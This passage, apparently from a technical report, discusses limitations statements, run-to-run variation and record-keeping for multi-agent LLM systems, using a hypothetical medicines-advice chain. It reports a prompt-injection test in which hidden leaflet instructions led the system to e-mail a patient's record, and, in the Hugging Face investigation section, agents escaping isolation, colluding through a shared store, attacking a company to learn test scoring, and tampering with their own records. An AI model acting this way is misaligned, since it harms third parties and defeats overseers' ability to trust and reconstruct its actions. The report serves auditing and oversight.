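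Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that documenting weaknesses could guide attackers, and they reported only what was already public. Disclosing that the chain loses dose limits gives an attacker little help, but disclosing the exact hidden instruction that makes the writer send out a patient's record could help a great deal. A provider can warn everyone that the system is unsafe without human approval and give the details only to deployers. This is compatible with the existing rules, since Article 13 requires instructions for deployers and A2A lets an agent show a fuller card to clients that have proved their identity.

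Cost is mainly an argument about testing. If a system has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $p$ only if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

This requires 59 runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. If customers can choose among three models for each of the four agents, there are 81 combinations, and testing them all to the 1% limit would take 24,219 runs. The provider can instead test one combination and, with almost no extra effort, state that the others are untested.

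Keeping the statement up to date takes more work. *Blueprints of Trust* calls for "living" system cards that record updates and repaired hazards across releases, like a software changelog. To avoid this work, a provider may rely on a permanent warning that the system can make mistakes, which is always true but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

### A limitations statement for the medicines system

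Suppose a hospital uses a version in which the checker receives the extracts and can return a note up to three times. The system stores leaflets for 30 days and can read records and send messages. Its provider could publish the following statement, here with invented results:

| Limitation | Test |
|---|---|
| The system omits some dose limits. Check the leaflet before relying on an answer of "safe". | Pharmacists compared 200 answers with leaflets that set a limit. The limit was missing from 14 answers (7%; 95% interval: 4% to 11%). |
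| It misses information that is available only in other languages. | Engineers asked 50 questions that only French or Spanish leaflets could answer. The system found none of those leaflets. |
| It may use an outdated leaflet for up to 30 days. | Engineers published new versions of 40 stored leaflets. The system used the old version in all 40 cases until the stored copy expired. |
| It may stop without an answer when leaflets conflict. A pharmacist must then decide. | In 9 of 60 questions with conflicting leaflets, the agents still disagreed after three revisions. |
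| Do not let it send messages without a person's approval. | Engineers hid instructions to e-mail a patient's record in 300 leaflets. The system tried to do so in 4 runs. Deployers can request the details. |
| Nobody has tested it for children, pregnant patients or combinations of more than two medicines. | None. Every test question concerned two medicines and an adult who was not pregnant. |
| Do not use it in an emergency. | In 500 timed runs, the slowest answer took six minutes. |
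| These results apply only to the listed model versions. | Engineers replaced the analyst's model and repeated the first test. The number of missing limits rose from 14 to 31. |

The hospital's pharmacists need the whole table, but a patient needs only the lines she can act on, such as those about pregnancy and emergencies. She needs to see them before she types her question.

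## Why the same system gives different results on two runs

According to the limitations statement for the medicines system, 14 of 200 answers lacked a dose limit. A hospital that repeats the test on the same questions might count 18, even if nobody has changed the system. Before complaining to the provider, the hospital needs to know how much the count normally varies between runs.

### Four meanings of "the same result"

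| What repeats | A case in the medicines system | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Both runs end with "Ask a pharmacist before taking both." | One run searched once and the other three times. |
| The actions | Both runs send the same search and open the same page. | The page changed overnight, so one answer is right and the other wrong. |
| The outcome | Both runs get the same 70 of 100 test questions right. | Another team with its own questions finds a success rate of 55%. |
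| The finding | Two teams both find that giving the checker the extracts raises accuracy. | Their systems get different questions right. |

"Text" here means the final answer. If every message and tool call repeated word for word, the actions would repeat too.

Which of these a team needs depends on how it uses the result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines two results $y$ and $y'$ as equivalent if $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$, where $\pi$ picks out the properties that the next step of the process relies on. Two differently written programs may be equivalent if they pass the same tests and need the same components. For the patient's answer, $\pi$ could record the verdict, the dose limit and any warning. If it recorded only the verdict, an answer missing the dose limit would count as equivalent to one that included it.

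### Sampling and rounding

The software usually draws each token at random, using the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same text. Some reasoning models do not accept this setting, so *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, had to leave it out for them.

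Hosted models can return different texts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, and the explanation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding 0.4 again gives 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. Adding it to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Real computers keep more digits, but a model adds a very large number of values for every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total was zero, but the program produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

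A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors, so rounding alone would not make two runs differ. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large calculation 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. The order changes because a provider's server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same question may be computed with slightly different arithmetic at noon and at midnight. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, accept this diagnosis in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and offer a mode that avoids the problem.

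A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token scores highest, and that requires a near tie. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested this on a committee of five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0. They altered the model's internal numbers at one token, then let it continue. The next ten tokens changed in 604 of 5,120 trials where the top two tokens had close scores, and in none of 2,560 where the top token was well ahead. Some of the alterations were as large as the internal state, so these figures show where a run is easily changed but not how often rounding changes a token.

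### Changes around the model

A provider can also replace a hosted model, or store its numbers with less precision, without changing the name customers use. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a replacement could have a large effect. It tested whether agents can handle things like temporary links and access codes, with 33 tasks and three attempts at each. At temperature 0, successive versions of GPT-5 succeeded on 23%, 71%, 49% and 75% of attempts. Those versions had different names, but if a provider made a change of that size silently, a working system could begin to fail and the trace would show the different outputs without the reason for them.

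Tools can also change between runs. A link in Wang and colleagues' tasks may expire, a service may be down for maintenance, or a server may refuse a request because too many arrived at once. An action that succeeds in a fast run can therefore fail in a slow one.

With several agents, results can also vary with the timing of messages. Suppose two searchers work at the same time and the orchestrator adds each extract to the analyst's context as it arrives. The leaflet with the dose limit may arrive first in one run and last in the next. The analyst's model then has a different input, so its note may differ even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. If three agents each post one message per round to a shared conversation, the messages can arrive in six orders, which makes 1,296 possible sequences over four rounds. An orchestrator that waits for all three messages and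 puts them in a fixed order would remove this variation.

Incidental details can have the same effect. In the simulations of *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), groups of agents still diverged at temperature 0. Each run gave the agents new names and identifiers, which became part of their conversations. A date or run number in the medicines system's instructions would also slightly change the input on each run.

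### How small differences grow

If each model call has an independent 95% chance of repeating exactly, a run of 4 calls has an 81% chance of repeating in full, and a run of 20 calls has a 36% chance. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of agents that search software for security holes, gives a general upper limit of $\kappa^L$ on the chance that two runs match throughout, where $L$ is the number of decisions in a run and $\kappa$ is the highest chance that any one decision repeats.

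Reducing the number of decisions therefore helps more than slightly improving each one. Over 20 calls, raising the chance that each call repeats its result from 95% to 96% would raise the chance of identical runs from 36% to 44%. Replacing ten of the calls with ordinary code instead would raise it to 60%. *Agentic Security* addresses a practical case of this problem, in which two customers rescanned unchanged code with an unchanged model and received different numbers of findings.

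These percentages concern identical runs. Once one agent's message differs between runs, the next agent works from a different context and is less likely to write the same message in both. But the patient may still get the same advice if only the wording changes. For example, if the analyst writes "limit of 20 mg" in one run and "no more than 20 mg" in another, the checker may approve both.

### Repeated runs of a single agent

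In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a benchmark score varies between runs of the same system. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults that an agent must repair so that the program passes its tests. They ran the full benchmark ten times for each of 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that runs an agent's loop) and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 single-agent runs. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

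Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. Their standard deviation, which measures how far a run typically falls from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points and was no lower at temperature 0 for any combination of model and scaffold. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the small increases in some combinations may be chance. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0 than at temperature 1 with the same scaffold (20.4% compared with 31.4%).

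Runs tended to diverge within the first 1% of their length. In one example, two runs at temperature 0 had to add a function to Django, a web framework, and their first 93 tokens were identical. One run then continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check", looked through a whole directory and succeeded. The change of wording may not have caused the failure, because the two runs could have differed again at any later token. Only repeated reruns from token 94, like those used to assign blame, could show how much the wording mattered.

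Scores do not show whether an agent took the same actions in each run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared the actions directly, again with single agents. Six models each did 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. One task was to find an e-mail and schedule a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, and the models ran at a temperature of 1.

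| What the study compared between runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Tools used and their order | Average similarity of 0.87, where 1 is identical |
| Details given to the tools, such as search words and dates | Average similarity of 0.69 |
| Final text | Identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons |

The details varied more when the request was vague (similarity 0.52) than when it was clear (0.72). Where the choice and order of tools were most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where they were least consistent. Yagubyan found no clear link between correctness and variation in the details, and calls this variation benign. That may be true of capital letters in a name, but a medicines system that searched for the wrong drug would also be varying only a detail. Consistent tool use does not prove reliability, since hard tasks may cause both inconsistency and mistakes. The fixed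 tools probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be on the open web.

### Repeated runs of several agents

Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, tested a system in which a planner and an architect direct temporary agents that write and run code, while a rule-based monitor checks the results. The system answered 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature 0.

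| Model | Correct answers in the three runs | Questions whose outcome changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 7 |

The totals hide some of the variation between runs. DeepSeek scored 60 on both of its first two runs, but the results by question type show that at least four questions went from right to wrong and at least four from wrong to right. Khurana calls the questions with the same outcome in all three runs deterministic, which is too strong, because a system that answers a question correctly 90% of the time would get it right in all three runs 73% of the time.

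The individual messages also vary between runs. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of private information leaks in several multi-agent frameworks, repeated runs with the same temperature and the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator). The recorded events had identical content in 84% of cases at temperature 0 and in about 90% at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7.

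Running the models on fixed equipment can remove the variation caused by rounding and server load, but small changes in the input can still lead to different decisions. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose among three options. On a single graphics processor with every setting fixed, repeated runs were identical. The researchers then gave the committees 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios: the original, ten rewordings and nine changes of formatting. Similar versions often led to different decisions. People had checked the rewordings, but these might still have shifted the meaning slightly. In the scenario reported in most detail, however, the committees also diverged when only the formatting changed.

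A system that gives advice about medicines would pass any test that repeats the same question if it had this weakness. Two patients who asked about the same tablets in different words could still get opposite advice.

Discussion seems to enlarge such differences. When each agent instead gave one independent judgement, decisions often depended less on the wording, though not in every scenario. Shimao and colleagues also repeated identical runs with hosted models at temperature 0 and measured how quickly the committees' average preferences moved apart. The figures below, for one scenario, are calculated from the published growth rates.

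| Committee | Growth in the distance between runs, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 2.5 times |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 5.0 times |
| Several models, assigned roles | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made differences between runs grow faster when all the agents used one model and slower when they used several, so more variety does not always make a committee less stable. A committee with a low growth rate may still start with large differences. Showing agents the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the growth in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it.

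In the committee with altered internal numbers, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 altered messages to the end of the discussion. All 15 led to lasting differences in the text. Four changed the agents' preferences or the decision, and three of those changed the final decision. They had selected the 15 cases, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed token changes the final decision.

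These studies show that multi-agent systems vary between runs and that discussion can enlarge a difference. They don't show that several agents are less repeatable than one agent doing an equally long task, because none compared a group with a single agent that made the same number of model calls. They also didn't test the effect of message timing, since Khurana's agents ran one after another and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's committee spoke in turn.

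### What variation does to published comparisons

A score from one run on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share answered correctly. For a score of 70% on 100 questions this is 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 61% to 79%. It allows both for variation between runs and for the team's choice of questions.

Averaging more runs reduces only the variation between runs. Suppose the system always answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly, never answers 20 correctly, and is right half the time on the other 20. Its score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points from run to run. Averaging ten runs lowers this to 0.7. The standard error for new questions of the same kind falls only from 4.6 to 4.1, because there are still only 100 questions. A larger test set reduces both the run-to-run variation and the standard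 error. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for agents, ran a hosted pipeline six times at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions, and the highest and lowest scores were 0.84 points apart.

An average also hides how dependable a system is on each question. Researchers therefore report the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ runs, written pass@$k$, and the chance of succeeding every time, written pass^$k$. If a task has a success rate of $p$ and the runs are independent,

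$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The table averages these over all tasks for five runs. The first two systems are invented, and the others come from Bjarnason and colleagues.

| System | Average score | At least once in five runs | Every time in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% success on every question | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 60 questions always right, 20 never, 20 half the time | 70% | 79.4% | 60.6% |
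| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Getting at least one correct result from several attempts is useful only if someone can tell which one is correct. A programmer can run tests on five repairs and keep one that passes, but a patient with five conflicting answers about her tablets has no similar way to check them. A medicines service should therefore look at how often all of the system's answers to the same question are right.

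To decide whether one system is better than another, a team has to compare the claimed gain with the variation between runs. If the gain is $\Delta$ and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed for each system as

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gain of five points takes 2 runs of each system, a gain of two points takes 9, and a gain of one point takes 36. A paper that reports one run of each system, at 31% and 33%, has therefore not shown an improvement.

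In Khurana's results, allowing agents to revise their code raised DeepSeek's score on the database questions from 59% to 61%, but the same full system scored 60%, 60% and 64% when rerun. Those reruns have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so detecting a two-point gain would take about 21 runs of each version. Removing the step in which the architect criticises its own plans raised the score from 61% to 68%. That gain is about twice the typical difference between two single runs, so it is worth retesting before anyone removes the step.

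These calculations assume that both systems answer the same questions. Comparing scores from two papers that used different questions is less reliable. If systems with true success rates of 70% and 75% each answer a different set of 100 questions once, the worse system will score higher about one time in five.

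## What must be recorded to repeat or reconstruct a run

Suppose a pharmacist reports on Friday that the medicines system left a dose limit out of an answer on Tuesday. An engineer asks the same question, and the new answer includes the limit. Because results vary between runs, she cannot tell whether Tuesday's answer was a rare error or something has changed since. She needs a record of Tuesday's run, and what it must contain depends on how she wants to use it.

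### Replay, rerun and reconstruction

| Method | What the engineer does | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the system's software again, but feeds it Tuesday's stored responses instead of calling the models and tools | Do the same responses lead to the same answer? What changes if she alters one step and keeps everything before it? |
| Live rerun | Asks the question again with today's models and tools | How often does the system make this mistake now? |
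| Reconstruction | Runs nothing and works from the records | What did each agent receive on Tuesday, and where did the limit disappear? |

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores each model response under a hash, a code calculated from the whole request. When the same request comes up in a replay, the software returns the stored response without calling the model. A hash alone cannot distinguish two identical requests that got different responses, such as a search that failed and then succeeded. SymTrace, the recording system in *Repair or Resample?*, also checks each request's position in the run and stops the replay at the first mismatch.

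If the engineer changes the code so that the checker receives the extracts, the searcher's and the analyst's requests still match the record, so she can replay their stored responses. The checker's request is new and has no stored response, so she has to rerun the test with live models from that step on.

*Repair or Resample?* tested such a partial replay on its 536 failed runs, each tried three times at temperature 0. Complete reruns reproduced the original failure in 68.0% of attempts. Replaying the steps before the failure and running the rest live reproduced it in 80.8%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps, as it did for 71% of the failures, and about 26 points when it covered nine or more. The live steps could still differ from the original run. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused during the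 replay. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgements confirmed five errors.

Successes were no more stable. When the same study repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 39 of them failed at least once.

An auditor may not need a replay or a rerun. Mandl and colleagues argue that traceability requires the starting state, the path the run took, the results of any checks, the accepted result, and acceptance conditions fixed in advance, but not the ability to produce the same tokens again. An auditor of Tuesday's run needs to see that the checker approved the note without the extracts, and generating an identical note would not help with that.

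### What the record should hold

For the medicines system, a sufficient record would include:

| Item | What to store | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The exact version, the provider, the temperature and any seed | The provider replaced the analyst's model on Wednesday |
| Full prompts | Each agent's instructions, the patient's question and the tool definitions | The analyst had to keep its note under 100 words |
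| What each agent saw | The complete context of every model call, after any shortening | The software cut off the end of the leaflet before the analyst read it |
| Tool inputs and results | Search terms, whole leaflets, errors and retries | The leaflet online has changed since Tuesday |
| Message order | The position of every message and call | The checker gave its verdict before a second leaflet arrived |
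| Code and environment | Versions of the orchestrator and other software, stored leaflets and shared memory | The searcher used an outdated stored copy |

*PACE* (2026), which presents a way to control what agents may do with tools, includes a manifest of this kind. Its fields identify the code, the packaged software environment, the data, the model revision and the seed. A replay counts as successful only if every deterministic field matches. If the software calls the models again, the researchers report the result as a non-deterministic replication.

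A record can have every field and still mislead. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 runs of single agents on invented financial tasks and described several defects in the logs:

- They gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had not set a temperature.
- When the software could not find a decision in an agent's output, it filled in a default one, and the logs did not mark the difference.
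- When an agent's decisions differed between runs, the software rewrote the logs with empty lists of tool results, so evidence was missing for the cases that most needed explaining.

The engineer should copy the settings from the request actually sent and mark missing data as missing. Hashes can detect a change, but as Khatchadourian points out, nobody can explain the change without the content itself.

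The record limits which differences an investigator can find between runs. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, an agent examined the same negative-price trade in three runs and chose to quarantine it each time, but it made a call to escalate the problem to a person only in the first run. Across 50 tasks of this type, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of tasks, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. A log of final decisions would have missed most of this variation.

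### Traces and provenance graphs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its traces consist of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call or a search, with its start and end times and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields in these spans common names, so products from different companies can read the same traces.

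In the medicines chain, the orchestrator starts all four agents, so all four spans link back to it. These links do not show whose output each agent used, which the arrows of the execution graph represent.

The World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, W3C PROV, can store those arrows. It describes things, the activities that used or produced them, and who or what was responsible. For example, the analyst's model call is an activity that used the extracts and produced the note. An engineer could query this graph and find that the checker's call never used the extracts. The graph alone does not give the order of independent steps, and SymTrace stores that order separately.

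*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) lists further omissions. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI do not cover replay or protection against tampering. OpenLineage, a standard for tracking data through processing pipelines, has no terms for model calls or agent runs. Commercial tracing services keep records that can be altered. The report describes the author's own recording tool, which stores each run as a set of files that a team can sign and replay, and includes no new experiments.

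Any recording tool needs a rule for what happens when recording fails. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue, so a fault in the recorder cannot stop the service, but the record may have a gap. A hospital might prefer to withhold an answer if the system failed to record how it was produced.

### Making runs easier to repeat

Teams can also reduce the variation by making inference independent of the batch, as SGLang's deterministic mode aims to do. Mandl and colleagues mention two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, that use verification and padding. A customer of a hosted model can't make this change, because the provider runs the server. Batch-independent inference also doesn't prevent differences caused by a changed leaflet or a different message order, and a mistake that the model makes consistently will recur.

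Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, tested this in August 2026 on two invented tasks, each with four steps in a fixed order: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. The harness, ordinary code around the agent, allowed one tool per step, checked each result and retried failures up to a limit. A fuller version also required the agent to submit its plan in a fixed format before using any tool.

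The table shows the share of 100 runs whose entire trace matched the most common one, and how the full harness changed the median running time.

| Task and model | No harness | Harness | Harness with fixed plan format | Time compared with no harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% | −14% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% | −25% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% | +47% |
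| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% | +41% |

Runs with the full harness used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than runs with no harness. Task success started between 97% and 100%, and ended at 98% for the first combination and 100% for the others. The 98% comes from the paper's results section; its abstract gives 100% for all four combinations.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from no longer recording the wording of the model's plans. In successful runs, the tools, the order of steps and the outputs were almost identical even without a harness, but the wording of the plan varied, for example from "load_document" to "Load Document". The full harness converts each accepted plan to a standard form and logs that form instead of the model's own text, so an investigator could not later find the original plan in that log.

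The medicines chain already has a fixed order of steps, so this kind of harness would change little. A fixed format for the analyst's note, with a required field for the dose limit, would help more, although the analyst could still wrongly enter "none".

Simulated tools keep reruns from having real effects, and they remove another source of variation by giving the same reply to the same request. Khatchadourian notes that a list of stored replies is not enough, because the agent may make a new request. The team then needs a rule for handling it, such as stopping the run or searching a frozen collection of leaflets. Even a good simulation only shows how the system behaves with those leaflets, not with the ones online today.

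With open weights, a team can prevent silent replacement of the model by storing its file, the software that runs it and the settings. The team can also keep everything fixed, as Shimao and colleagues did for their identical runs. It must then maintain suitable equipment, and may have to give up a stronger hosted model.

Once a provider retires a hosted model, the original system can't be rerun live. The engineer can still reconstruct the run or replay it unchanged, but she can't alter a message and see how the original model would have responded. For example, she can't test whether a longer word limit would have kept the dose in the note. A team that expects to investigate a failure should therefore do its repeated runs before the retirement date and store the results.

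### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had launched many separate agents, with no connections between them in the design. They became a multi-agent system when their outputs began to enter one another's contexts. Each transcript covered only one agent, and no orchestrator had a trace of the whole system. Something similar happened at Google DeepMind in September 2026, when, according to Molinari and Bettineschi, 100 agents coordinated to cheat on an evaluation.

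Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct the July events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records they had. The shared store contained 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembling these produced more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the agents' private reasoning.

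To recover the missing arrows, the investigators matched messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, which also tested whether the record was complete. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with search terms related to the attack. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack in a random sample. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied every transcript from the relevant runs that mentioned the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author.

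They concluded that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. The transcripts captured less of it, a bit over 90%, because many had gaps. Some agents' environments had been reset, which erased their recent history. One agent's reasoning mentioned messages it had apparently written but did not remember sending.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the known times around it, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours.

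With this material, they could establish roughly when the agents found the board, how many joined the attack and how they divided the work. They also found a hierarchy that nobody had designed, in which nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal answers. That conclusion relies partly on the agents' private reasoning, which may not be faithful.

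Other matters remained uncertain:

- **Falsified records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had tampered with, so the record did not match what had actually run. All the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- **Missing communication.** Some agents also exchanged information elsewhere, although probably only a small share of the total.
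- **Unexplained events.** Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why.
- **Unreliable readers.** The investigators could not read everything, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the incident had used the same model, and the investigators could not exclude the possibility that their analysts were misleading them.

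Signing the transcripts would not have solved the first problem, because these tool results were already false when the software recorded them. If a separate log of what the computer ran had been kept out of the agents' reach, the investigators could have compared the transcripts against it. Storing records out of reach seems to have helped when some agents edited log files they could access, because the transcripts the investigators used came from a different mechanism and were unaffected.

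A live rerun was also impossible because about 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. Neither the investigators nor, according to OpenAI, its own researchers could query the model, so they could not test whether a different instruction would have stopped an agent from joining.

The investigation had limited independence. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. The investigation did not cover events before or after the chosen dates, including earlier unsanctioned message boards.

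To reconstruct a run, a team with an ordinary system needs to record every place that agents can both write to and read from, even if no agent is supposed to communicate there. In the medicines system, these places include the stored leaflets and the shared memory. A trace of only the orchestrator's messages would omit a note left during one patient's run for the next.

### How much to keep

A complete record of the medicines system contains patients' questions, and perhaps their medical records. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that replays agent runs as tests and removes sensitive values before writing anything to the record. This is safer than cleaning the files later, but the removed values cannot be recovered. A rule that deletes all numbers would remove the dose limit along with the patient's date of birth. The hospital could instead give engineers a redacted copy and keep the full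 version encrypted for a fixed period, accessible only for investigations of harm.

Text messages are easier to store than hidden messages. In an open discussion of 40 text messages of about 2 kilobytes each, saving every earlier message again with each new one would take about 1.6 megabytes. Saving each message once and listing which ones each agent saw would preserve the same information in about 80 kilobytes. Hidden messages are far larger, so a team that uses them may be able to keep only a sample.

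The hospital should keep full records of all runs, not just failed ones, for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and longer if the law requires it, because failures may not be noticed immediately. The pharmacist in the example reported the missing dose three days later. After that period, the hospital could save space by keeping only the records of reported failures and a random sample of the other runs, so that engineers can still compare failures with successes.

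Saving people's time is harder. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, but their AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, too many to check fully by hand. A pharmacist reviewing one answer from the medicines system has perhaps a few minutes. She could start with the answer, the leaflet passages it was based on, the checker's verdict and a list of what the checker received, each linked to the full record. In Tuesday's run, that list would show that the checker never received the leaflet.
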